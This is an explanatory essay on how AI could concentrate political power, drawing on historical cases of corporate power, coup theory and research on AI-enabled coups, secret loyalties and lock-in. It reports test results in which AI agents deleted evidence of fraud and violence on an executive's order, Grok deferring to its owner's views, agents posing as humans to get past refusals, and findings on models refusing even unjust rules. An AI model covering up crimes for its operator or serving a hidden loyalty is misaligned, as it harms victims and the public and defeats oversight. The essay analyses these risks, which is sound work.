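| 1833 | Charter Act | Ended its trading business, but let it go on governing India for the Crown |
| 1853 | Charter Act | Replaced the directors' patronage over civil service jobs with competitive exams |
| 1858 | Government of India Act | Transferred its territories and armies to the Crown |

Between the first two laws, Parliament nearly went much further. In 1783 the politician Charles James Fox proposed putting the company under commissioners named by Parliament. His opponents had an interest in the outcome, but they warned of a real danger, that Fox's allies would gain control of thousands of lucrative appointments in India. George III pressed the House of Lords to reject the bill, and then dismissed the government. The law that passed the next year left most appointments with the company's directors.

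The shareholders did well even as the company lost its power. The 1833 Act guaranteed them a dividend of 10.5% a year, which Indian taxpayers had to fund. In 1874, the year the company ceased to exist, the government bought them out at twice the face value of their stock.

Britain had brought the East India Company under control, but the government of India was still not accountable to Indians. A viceroy who answered to London replaced the company's directors, who had answered to its shareholders, and British rule lasted until 1947.

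### American railways and trusts

American railways bought a good deal of political influence, though they never governed the country. In the Crédit Mobilier scandal of 1872, newspapers revealed that insiders at the Union Pacific railway had sold congressmen shares in its construction company at a large discount. The House censured two members but expelled none.

*AI's railroad to corruption* (Zuckerman, 2026) compares the railway age with the present. It cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that American spending on AI data centres will reach $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63% of GDP a year. Spending on railways was 2.24% of GDP a year between 1870 and 1890. Investment on that scale favours the few who can pay for it. Zuckerman writes that wealth in the railway age went to a small group of industrialists, who formed *trusts*, alliances that let them charge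 monopoly prices, and often bribed politicians to leave them alone. He fears that AI could corrupt democracy in the same way.

The railway figure is money that investors spent, whereas much of the AI figure is a forecast. The two industries also have different kinds of power over their customers. Railway owners could make land valuable or worthless by deciding where to lay track, and many farmers had only one line within reach. Zuckerman expects AI companies to influence people's choices in hidden ways as AI becomes the main way to find information. But people can switch chatbots more easily than farmers could switch railways, at least while several companies offer good ones.

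Massachusetts adopted the secret ballot in 1888, sooner than Zuckerman suggests in noting that such reforms came decades later. Economic regulation, however, did take a long time to work. In 1887 Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to keep railway rates reasonable and stop secret discounts for favoured customers. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railway lawyer, advised a railway president not to try to abolish the commission. He explained that it satisfied the public's demand for supervision of the railways, while that supervision was almost entirely nominal. Olney became attorney general the next year. In 1897 the Supreme Court ruled that the commission had no power to set rates.

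The Sherman Act of 1890, which outlawed trusts that restrained trade, also worked poorly at first. In 1895 the Supreme Court let the sugar trust keep control of almost all American sugar refining, reasoning that manufacturing was not commerce.

Both laws gained force after 1900. The Supreme Court broke up a combination of the main north-western railways in 1904 and Standard Oil in 1911. Congress let the commission cap railway rates in 1906 and banned corporate donations to federal election campaigns in 1907. President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways for the war effort in December 1917, and the government handed them back in March 1920. By then, almost half a century after the Crédit Mobilier scandal, it was clear that the state could overrule the railways.

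### What so few cases can support

Three cases can't establish a general rule, and they weren't chosen at random. Historians study German industry so closely because of what the Nazis did. A fair test would also include countries where industry was concentrated and democracy survived. Cartels were legal and common in Sweden, Switzerland and the Netherlands in the 1930s, and none of these countries produced a dictator of its own. The Khmer Rouge seized power in Cambodia, which had hardly any large industry. Concentrated business power is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for dictatorship. Crane's claim that it helps a dictator who is already in office is more plausible, but the evidence here comes from one country.

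The state ended up in charge in all three cases, but these were three of the most powerful states in the world, and a weaker one might have lost. In 1954 the CIA helped overthrow Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Árbenz, who had taken land from the American company United Fruit. Historians disagree about how much the company's lobbying contributed to the coup.

The states also differed in how quickly they gained control over companies. Hitler needed about four years to show the Ruhr steelmakers that they could not refuse him. Britain took 93 years to move from the East India Company's first taxes in Bengal to direct rule, and the United States took almost 20 years to make its railway commission an effective regulator. Companies had allies in the British and American legislatures, and American courts protected their property. Such obstacles slow down honest regulators as well as would-be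 dictators.

In all three cases, rulers and owners were restrained by their need for many people to work, fight and obey. The East India Company held India with an army made up mostly of Indians. When soldiers of its Bengal Army rebelled near Delhi in May 1857, the company lost control of much of northern India within weeks, and Parliament took away its right to govern the following year. In July 1877, American railway workers went on strike over pay cuts, and militiamen in Pittsburgh sided with them. The authorities had to bring in troops from Philadelphia, who killed about 20 people. In March 1920, rebel troops seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Workers went on general strike, many civil servants refused to carry out his orders, and he gave up within five days. Such refusals would restrain rulers and owners much less if AI could do the work of soldiers, workers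 and civil servants.

Even without AI, rulers' need for people's cooperation often failed to restrain them. The German unions that had helped to defeat the Kapp putsch called no general strike in 1933, when millions of unemployed people might have taken the strikers' jobs. The Nazis dissolved the unions on 2 May. Hitler still needed millions of Germans to staff his offices, factories and armies, and most of those he called on did as he asked.

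## How AI could replace the people a ruler depends on

People obey rulers they dislike partly because refusing alone is dangerous. An officer can have a soldier arrested for ignoring an order to fire on a crowd, but if the whole regiment ignores it, the officer is in more danger than the soldiers are. So each soldier has to guess what the others will do. The civil servants and factory workers whom a new ruler needs right after taking power have to make the same guess about each other.

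### Why coups depend on expectations

In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh builds a theory of military coups around this kind of guess. He drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. Singh treats a coup as a *coordination game*, rather than as a battle that the side with more troops might be expected to win, or an election that would favor the side with more public support. He defines a coordination game as a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", as quoted in Good Authority's review of the book, *anyone planning a coup should read this first*.

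An invented example shows how this can lead people to support a coup they oppose. Suppose an officer prefers the existing government. He rates the harm to himself of betraying it as 2, and of ending up on the losing side, whichever that is, as 10. If he gives the plotters a 50% chance of winning, his expected harm is 5 if he stays loyal (half of 10) and 7 if he joins them (half of 10, plus 2), so he stays loyal. At 70%, it is 7 if he stays loyal and 5 if he joins, so he joins. He switches once the chance passes 60%, and his defection makes the next officer think the plotters are more likely to win.

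Plotters therefore put much of their effort into appearing to have already won. Another review, in Australian Outlook, describes what Singh calls "making a fact", or bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has changed sides. Seizing the main radio station lets plotters make that claim to everyone at once. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote the 2025 report on the subject, recounts a quieter tactic from Singh's book. The leader calls the top commanders together, announces that all of them have agreed to a coup, and waits. If nobody objects, each commander leaves thinking that the others support it. A tenth of an army can win this way even if most of the rest prefer the old government, as long as they don't know that others share their preference.

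A coup can also fail because people come to expect it to fail. The Soviet hardliners who tried to take power in August 1991 included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB. But they failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, president of the Russian republic, and that evening the state television news showed him standing on a tank and calling for resistance. Commanders began to hesitate, the KGB's elite Alpha unit balked at storming the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

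### Fifty accomplices or five

The fewer people a plot needs, the less likely it is that someone will refuse to take part. Suppose each person independently has a 5% chance of refusing. With 50 people, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If AI systems take over most of the work and the plotters need only five people, the chance that nobody refuses rises to about 77%.

These figures are unreliable if Singh is right that people in a coup watch one another. In the extreme case, all 50 follow the same rumour, so either everyone refuses or nobody does. The chance that nobody refuses is then 95%, the same as for one person, and cutting the group to five doesn't help the plotters. Plotters also choose whom to approach and avoid likely objectors. Needing many accomplices therefore protects a country less than the 8% figure suggests. But each person's 5% chance of refusing can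 also change. An officer who is almost certain to obey while the plotters seem to be winning may be almost certain to refuse a day later, after seeing Yeltsin on television.

Copies of an AI model act more alike than any group of people. If a million copies of one model run a country's offices, its training and instructions largely determine in advance whether they will carry out an unlawful order. Depending on how well the model was trained, a plotter could find that all of the copies refuse or that none do.

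Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three things that would make an AI-enabled coup more likely: AI workforces loyal to a single leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and one group's exclusive access to the strongest systems.

### AI that follows one leader

A head of government could openly have official AI systems follow him instead of the law. Davidson distinguishes a military coup from an *executive coup*, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his power one at a time, as in Venezuela. Mature democracies have been good at preventing military coups, but Davidson thinks they look less secure against executive ones. A leader who attempts an executive coup needs many helpers, so he has to offer them a cause they can support in good conscience. He would not need to offer one to AI systems that simply follow instructions.

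American soldiers are especially hard to win over, because they are loyal to the Constitution and expect their comrades to be too. Military robots would have whatever loyalty their makers gave them. Davidson told AXRP that current law might allow the government to program the robots to follow only the president's instructions.

No army can yet replace its infantry with robots, and software alone can't occupy a radio station. Davidson argues that plotters would not need the whole army. He thinks it would be enough if 10% of its systems served them and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. That might be enough, but human soldiers would still make up much of the other 90%, and they could defeat the plotters' forces once they realised how small those forces were.

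The plotters would also have to govern afterwards. Davidson mentions soldiers in Ghana who seized power but handed it back because so much of society was unhappy with how they governed. AI could help with governing too, if it could do the jobs of people who refused to cooperate. But robots and data centres need electricity, spare parts and repairs. A ruler could probably replace soldiers some time before he could replace power station engineers, so even with an automated army he would still need some people's cooperation.

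Office workers may be easier to replace than either. Rose Hadshar says in her interview with 80,000 Hours that by the time a head of state tries to cancel an election, AI may already have taken over the jobs of many officials who would have opposed him. A human official who sees something illegal can call a journalist or a member of parliament, but an AI system may have no good way to raise the alarm.

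### Loyalties that nobody else knows about

A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition, deliberately built into an AI system, to serve a particular person or group. Because it is hidden, officials can't object to it as they could to a model that openly obeys the president. In Hadshar's example, the head of an AI company has a secret loyalty built into the company's models, and each generation passes it on to the next. The company pulls ahead of its rivals and becomes one of the only suppliers to the government and the army. The executive might never order the models to seize anything, because it could be enough for them to ignore certain orders at the right moment.

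A plan like this would have to get past many people. The company's engineers, outside testers and military buyers all have reason to look for hidden behaviour, and a government with several suppliers does not depend entirely on one of them. It isn't clear how well these people would detect it. In 2025 Anthropic reported an exercise in which it trained a model to have a hidden objective, though not loyalty to a person, and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth team failed; like most customers of AI models, it could use the model but could not see its internal workings or training data.

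Outsiders might also take over systems whose makers were honest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists cyberattacks and political subversion among the ways to gain control of an automated army. It notes that a cyberattack would be especially tempting because it could let the attacker control an enemy's weapons as well as disable them.

### What a three-month lead is worth

A small group with exclusive access to the strongest AI could plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone trying to stop it. A mild form of exclusive access already exists. In April 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for public release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it only to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their own systems first. This was probably safer than releasing it to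 everyone, but it meant a private company decided who could use the model to defend themselves.

According to Cotra, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. How much such a lead matters depends on how fast capability grows. A company three months ahead is ahead by a factor of about 1.2 if capability doubles every year, but by a factor of 8 if it doubles every month, as it might in an intelligence explosion.

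Cotra sees two ways the leading company could use such an advantage. It could sell the police and the army models that were loyal to its chief executive instead of the normal chain of command, which she writes would be as if foreign double agents ran the government. It could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

A factor of 8 is less conclusive than it sounds. Capability has no agreed unit, and a system with eight times the capability may not be eight times as good at winning a war. The rival also reaches the leader's present level three months later, so the leader has to gain a lasting advantage before then. It might take over other people's computers in that time, but weapons need factories, and Cotra's second possibility depends on AI making them far faster than anyone can now. Rivals could also close the gap sooner by hiring the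 leader's researchers or stealing its model, and a shortage of chips could slow the leader down.

A vigilant government could find the company's data centres and send in the police. In June 2026, Anthropic shut off two models one day after the Commerce Department ordered it to restrict them. Linch, a reader commenting on Cotra's essay, thought partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Nationalisation would stop an ambitious chief executive, but it would also give exclusive access to the company's AI to a head of government, who already has an army. A government would also find it harder to notice a threat, and so to respond, if a company used its best model only internally.

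### More power for an elected president

A president can become less dependent on officials without staging a coup. The US executive branch has nearly three million employees, and no president can check what most of them do. Civil servants can delay an order, misread it or never hear of it. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and that nothing would happen. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, argues that the difficulty of controlling the bureaucracy has restrained presidents more than the Constitution has. Rozenshtein found the bureaucracy very hard to govern when he worked as a lawyer at the Justice Department.

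Rozenshtein imagines "TrumpGPT", a model trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Officials would have to run their memos and recommendations past it. He estimates that a president today has time for 20 or 30 major issues and delegates the rest, but the model could supply a presidential opinion even on wetlands permits or the labelling of organic food.

Rozenshtein thinks the government has already taken the first steps. In January 2025 the Trump administration offered federal employees deferred resignation by email. According to Rozenshtein, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting office, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort the replies. DOGE later asked employees to list what they had done that week and used AI to judge whether their work was essential. Software that can do this could also search their messages for signs of disloyalty.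 Meta could not have prevented any of it, because anyone can download Llama 2 and run it.

AI could also increase what a president is able to do with an obedient bureaucracy. Rozenshtein describes four ways:

- Constant AI-enabled attacks could turn emergency powers, which courts rarely restrict, into permanent ones.
- Automated surveillance could detect every breach of a law. Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would ignore most minor breaches, since they lacked the staff to pursue them all.
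- The government could send each citizen personalised messages in unlimited numbers, because the First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech.
- Secret military AI could complete an operation in minutes, before Congress or even the president had heard of it.

He said that most of this was possible with the AI of 2025 or soon would be. His example was Project Maven, the military programme that Google abandoned, where 20 people using AI now do work that used to take 2,000.

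However, getting lawful orders carried out does not make a president an autocrat. Slow officials hold up good policies as well as bad ones, and voters who elected a president to make changes may reasonably resent them. Rozenshtein himself wants the government to use AI, which he thinks could make it faster and less biased. The danger is that a system built to carry out every lawful order efficiently may carry out an unlawful one just as efficiently, once the officials who might have questioned it are gone.

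Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, expects the bigger change to come at the top of government. *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026) describes a model that would draw on information from across the government and advise the president directly. DiNapoli finds few legal obstacles to it, because most current limits on the government's use of AI come from executive orders and agency directives that a president need not follow. The president could still not use the model for unconstitutional surveillance, Congress could attach conditions to its funding, and the Constitution may forbid handing over certain decisions. DiNapoli also worries that the model might flatter the president.

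Neither system would make a president independent, because a president who relied on a model instead of three million employees and a cabinet would depend heavily on whoever built it and kept it running. If that were a company, its power and the president's would be closer to merging.

This could take a long time, since governments are slow to adopt new technology. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, expect AI to reach the federal workforce "sooner or later, in this administration or a future one". The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* reports that by 13 April 2026 the executive branch had listed 3,611 uses of AI, 1,818 of them in operation or on trial. That is fast for a government, but a "use" may be a tool that drafts letters, so the total is a poor measure of how many decisions officials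 have handed over to AI.

### Citizens without bargaining power

Hadshar is concerned about coups, but she also expects wealth and confusion to matter a great deal. She describes an oligarchy in which elections still work, but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems from big technology companies, and the systems favour politicians who approve of those companies. The most powerful organisations turn public opinion against their opponents and make deals with anyone who might obstruct them, rather than building robot armies. Change is so fast, or the powerful obscure it so well, that most people don't understand what is happening in time to object.

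Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, pointed out that rich companies already buy influence and spread misinformation, and that today's AI had not made either dramatically worse. Hadshar agreed that she would expect only a moderate concentration of power, within the historical range, if AI stopped improving. Her argument depends on AI eventually doing most or all human work.

AI would make it much easier to turn money into labour. A billionaire who wants a million people to work on a project has to find people with the right skills, persuade them to take part and manage an organisation that becomes less efficient as it grows. Nobody can quickly create more workers, either. With capable enough AI, the billionaire could buy more computing power and run more copies of a model, at least until chips ran short. Poorer people could use AI too, but they could afford far less of it.

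Ordinary people would also lose their bargaining power if AI could do their work. Rulers can lock up workers, but they can't take away a person's ability to work and use it without them. So even poor people have something to withhold, as long as somebody needs their work.

Governments would also lose a financial reason to care about their citizens. The US federal government gets about half its revenue from individual income tax and about a third from payroll taxes, so it gains when people are healthy, educated and employed. If wages collapsed, it might have to rely on taxes from a few AI companies, whose owners' complaints would then matter more to it than those of the unemployed.

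Countries that live off oil are the nearest precedent. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries with more oil wealth tend to be less democratic. One explanation is that rulers with oil money can keep taxes low and so face less pressure to give people a say. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

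A democracy that prepares early might keep control of its AI wealth, for example by taxing AI companies and paying everyone a share. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents an annual dividend from a state fund built on oil revenue. But oil cannot do people's jobs, so even the richest oil states have needed soldiers, officials and workers, some hired from abroad. A government with enough capable AI and robots might need far fewer people, whether citizens or foreigners.

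Citizens would still have the vote, but it protects them only if the people or machines that enforce the law respect the result. Hadshar doubts that the powerful would always be generous to people who had lost their leverage, noting that rich countries let people in poor countries starve even though preventing it would cost them little. She thinks that even in a comfortable welfare state, people would be worse off without a real say in decisions. This could all happen without anyone planning it, through *gradual disempowerment*, a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government.

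### How models behave now

At least one AI system has already shown some deference to its owner. In July 2025, soon after xAI released its Grok 4 model, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it searched for Musk's posts on the subject. Willison found nothing in its standing instructions to do this. He suspected that the model had inferred whose opinion to consult from the facts that xAI had built it and Musk owned xAI. xAI gave a similar explanation and changed the instructions.

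This suggests that a model can come to favour its owner without anyone building that in. It was not a secret loyalty, since nobody seems to have intended it and users spotted it within days because Grok displayed its searches. An earlier incident did involve deliberate interference. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and admitted that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process.

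Researchers have also begun to test whether models will help people gain power over others. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half of them American and half Chinese, on 576 requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's. It also included 192 requests that would shift no power but that a cautious model might refuse, such as writing dark fiction.

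| Type of request | Average share refused |
|---|---|
| Gain power at nobody's expense | 3.1% |
| Reduce someone else's power without gaining any | 14.5% |
| Take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Take power from an individual | 13.8% |
| Take power from a whole society | 41.3% |
| Comparison requests that shift no power | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused power grabs more often than the other two kinds of power-shifting request, and they refused more often as the number of people who would lose power grew. They still helped with more than half of the power grabs against whole societies. The requests mentioned no illegal or harmful methods, though, and people may have every right to compete for a rival's job or licence, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. The models might respond very differently to an order to arrest a judge.

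The differences between models are more worrying, because a plotter could pick a compliant one. Average refusal rates for power-shifting requests ranged from 1% to 35%. Martorell and colleagues also sent each request only once, and a persistent user might overcome some refusals. They switched off the models' ability to reason before answering, but this probably did not make the models look more compliant than they are, because reasoning lowered the average refusal rate in a preliminary check on eight models.

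Models were more likely to refuse if the user claimed to be an AI agent, especially when the request was for help gaining power over an individual. This could hinder a ruler whose AI workers needed help from other people's models, though the workers might get around it by posing as humans.

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested a more blatant order, in which a chief executive tells an AI agent to delete messages containing evidence of fraud and violence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 raised the alarm about a possibly injured employee in the basement. Other agents deleted the messages, some after reasoning explicitly about the crimes. One described the situation as an "existential threat" to the bank and its leadership, and so put the employer's interests above the victim's.

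The models in such tests behave as their developers trained them to. A chief executive or ruler who controlled the training could try to remove a model's objections from every copy at once, whereas Singh's plotters have to persuade each officer separately.

More refusals would not always protect people. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that models refuse to help users evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. After a coup, the plotters would make the rules, and a model that refused to help anyone break them would serve the new government, even if nobody had built a secret loyalty into it.

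## How likely the routes are, and how lasting the harm

A ruler with obedient AI would still have to defeat everyone who objected. The forecaster nonplus puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives this century and that somebody solves alignment. Nonplus published the estimate on 26 November 2026 in the newsletter of Forethought, the research group that also published the report on AI-enabled coups.

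### Autocrats, presidents and chief executives

Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government, and two of these are larger than any other route.

In one route, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. No court or parliament can stop its ruler at home, but he faces many obstacles abroad. American companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, and the US government restricts chip sales to China. Even with the best AI, the ruler would have to subdue or far outgrow the rest of the world. No country earns more than a quarter of global GDP today, according to 80,000 Hours, and several rival countries have nuclear weapons.

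In the other route, the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. The politician has authority over the army, and the company supplies AI that can replace officials who refuse to help. Together they would have to get past elections, courts, the legislature, rival AI companies and the company's own staff. They would also have to trust each other, and Trump and Musk were threatening each other in public less than a year into their alliance.

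Democracies have rarely fallen in rich countries. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in *Modernization* (1997) that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, though Turkey may have become an exception since. Wealth probably protects democracy partly because many people own some of it and would lose it under a dictator, so this record is less reassuring for a country where most income goes to the owners of AI.

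The leader of an AI company who acts without a politician faces the same obstacles and must also overcome opposition from the government. Mainly for that reason, nonplus gives such routes only about 8 percentage points, roughly a third of the total. A president who plans a takeover does not have this problem, because he commands the police who would otherwise arrest him.

Seizing one country would not by itself give a group control of humanity's future. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the best strategy for world domination might be to stage a coup first in the United States, or in whichever country leads in superhuman AI, and expand from there. If so, even the likelihood of a global takeover depends heavily on the health of American institutions.

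### From 23% to 10%

Suppose there is a 70% chance that superintelligence arrives this century and, if it does, a 60% chance that somebody solves alignment. The chance of both is 42%, so the 23% estimate, which assumes both, falls to about 10%.

The 70% and 60% are only illustrations. Using 90% and 80% instead gives about 17%, while 50% and 30% give about 3%. Progress on alignment raises the result. If the chance of solving it rose from 60% to 90% and nothing else changed, the result would rise from 10% to 14%.

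The result covers only one of the ways that AI could concentrate power. It excludes, for example, a junta of 200 people and a dictator who needed only the AI of 2027. The other 58% also includes dangerous outcomes, such as those in which superintelligence arrives and nobody can control it.

nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model, and the model's inputs were more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a route into steps can expose a contradiction in someone's thinking, but it adds no evidence, and small differences in the inputs multiply. A route with four steps has a 6% chance of success if each step has a 50% chance, and a 24% chance if each has 70%. Few people could say with confidence whether a future president has a 50% or a 70% chance of getting round the courts.

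nonplus gives wide ranges for this reason. Careful forecasters also disagree enormously about questions of this kind. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. "Superforecasters", who have excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%.

The 23% is therefore best read as one informed person's opinion that the danger is not negligible, but not the most likely outcome. The ranking of the routes deserves more weight than the number because readers can check the argument behind it against events. Since 2025 the US government has repeatedly forced AI companies to change course, and no company has come close to overpowering it.

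### Amodei's list

Dario Amodei ranked dangerous actors in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, based on who has the best access to AI, who already has political power and who has a history of repression. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with competitive AI, then non-democratic countries with large data centres, and finally AI companies. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

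Amodei admitted that it was awkward for the head of an AI company to include AI companies, the last group on his list. They have the data centres, the models and the expertise, he wrote, and some are in daily contact with huge numbers of users. But they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what they would have to do to seize power would be illegal or at least very suspicious. This is close to nonplus's reasoning, though Amodei ranked his worries without giving probabilities.

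Amodei has an interest in the order of his list. He has long argued for keeping advanced chips out of China, which would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors, and ranking AI companies last suits Anthropic. His choice for second place is harder to explain as self-interest, because the American government was then Anthropic's customer, though a month later it was threatening to blacklist the company.

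A list of separate actors also leaves out partnerships between them. One of nonplus's two largest routes is a partnership between a president and a company, which Amodei's ranking lists separately, in second and fourth place. If such partnerships are the main danger in a democracy, it matters less which partner seems more dangerous alone.

### What 272 experts thought

A *Delphi study* asks experts the same questions several times. Between rounds, they read one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and may change their answers, so they can clear up misunderstandings without deferring to whoever is most famous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025. The experts rated the likely severity of 24 risks from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), first assuming no new safeguards and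 then assuming that governments and organisations adopted practical, cost-effective ones.

Power centralisation came fourth:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing to build AI) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
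| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

A gap of 0.02 on a five-point scale is negligible, so four risks effectively tied for first in the experts' ratings. The 18% is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 25%.

This 18% does not support nonplus's 23%, because an expert could expect a catastrophe as the study defined it and still think permanent dictatorship very unlikely. The experts were looking only five years ahead, and a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. The researchers gave "authoritarian lock-in" the same severity rating as the financial loss, though they concede the two may not be equivalent.

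The experts expected safeguards to cut the chance of catastrophe from racing by more than half, but the chance from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. One expert called power centralisation "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits. The panel also gave AI developers and governments the most responsibility for dealing with most of the 24 risks. For power centralisation, this means relying on those most likely to cause the harm to prevent it.

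The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that 75% of the roughly 350 experts in another survey expect non-state actors to gain leverage over the state. Almost 70% think frontier AI companies will be the most powerful non-state actors by 2035. These results and nonplus's low figure for companies can both be right, because a company can have a lot of leverage over a government that it could never overthrow. Regulatory capture, for example, requires no coup, and it was one of these experts' main concerns.

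### How dictatorships have ended

*Lock-in* is a state of affairs so stable that later generations cannot change it. No dictatorship has achieved it so far. Dictatorships have ended or softened because the ruler died, a successor wanted different policies, people revolted, the economy failed, or a foreign army invaded. Anyone who predicts lock-in has to explain why AI would prevent all of these from changing a dictatorship.

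In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings removed about a tenth. An army and a bureaucracy of AI systems that obey the ruler would therefore protect him from insiders, the most common threat, as well as from popular uprisings.

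Authoritarian regimes usually survive the death of a ruler in office. *When Dictators Die* (2016), by Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and reported that the regime survived in 92% of cases. Successors can still change a great deal. Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin and freed many of his political prisoners, and Deng Xiaoping dismantled much of Mao's economic system. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), considered succession a weak point of totalitarian states. He gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more.

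AI might remove this weak point in two ways. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI-driven research could drastically extend healthy lifespans, and dictators would surely be among the first to receive treatment. AI might also keep a ruler's values in force after the ruler dies. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that digital storage could preserve a detailed description of someone's values without error. AI systems could then enforce those values for millions of years, and possibly trillions.

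A dead ruler's instructions are much easier to copy perfectly than to apply to a world he never imagined, a problem courts also face with old constitutions. If people are allowed to reinterpret his wishes, one of them may reverse his policies, as Khrushchev reversed some of Stalin's, but a regime that forbids reinterpretation could be too rigid to survive unexpected events. A faithful enough model of the ruler's mind could avoid this problem by answering new questions as he would have. Rozenshtein's imaginary "TrumpGPT" is a crude version of such a model, and nobody knows whether one good enough to trust for a century is possible.

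Revolts work when soldiers hesitate to use force and the state needs striking workers back, and AI could weaken both pressures. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) add in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, which might make it harder for citizens to organise.

Economic failure does not always bring down an autocracy. A famine killed hundreds of thousands of North Koreans in the 1990s, and the Kim family is still in power. The Soviet Union's leaders were less ruthless, and decades of poor growth helped persuade them to attempt the reforms that brought the system down. An autocracy with capable AI might avoid such stagnation. It could then afford both loyal police and better living standards, and its leaders would have less reason to reform.

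Dictatorships can fall to foreign rivals, which defeated Nazi Germany in 1945 and drove the Khmer Rouge out of Phnom Penh in 1979. AI would remove this threat only if one state became too powerful for any coalition to resist, or if the surviving powers agreed to leave one another alone. Several dictatorships with such an agreement could last as long as a single dominant one. Without either condition, each ruler would still have to keep up with the others and could not be sure of keeping power for good. The case for lock-in is therefore weakest when several independent countries have strong AI.

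### Who guards the machines

AI may also create new ways for a ruler to fall. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) summarises a Foreign Affairs article he wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier. He explains that dictators have usually had to choose between loyal subordinates and competent ones, because the general who wins wars is also the best placed to start a coup. AI could let dictators watch their officials more closely, or do without them.

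Closer monitoring has had mixed results. Gunitsky gives the example of Zero Trust, a Chinese system that searched over 150 state databases and identified 8,700 officials suspected of embezzling money or favouring relatives. It worked so well that the bureaucrats under scrutiny pressed local governments to drop it, which they began to do in 2019.

A ruler who replaces officials with AI comes to depend on the engineers who build, maintain and retrain the systems, and he can't judge the quality of their work. They could decide which threats he hears about, or delay a warning while a rival marched on the capital. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman emperors' bodyguards, who eventually auctioned the throne. Russia already gives tech workers special treatment. When IT specialists began to leave in 2022, the government offered them deferments from conscription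 and subsidised mortgages.

Most autocracies cannot build frontier AI, so some of the people who keep their rulers in power, and could remove them, will be foreigners. The United Arab Emirates plans to have AI agents take over half of its federal government's operations within two years. OpenAI and Oracle, which will operate the country's largest AI data centre, are both subject to American law. Washington could use that law to cut off their services, as it did with Anthropic's models in June.

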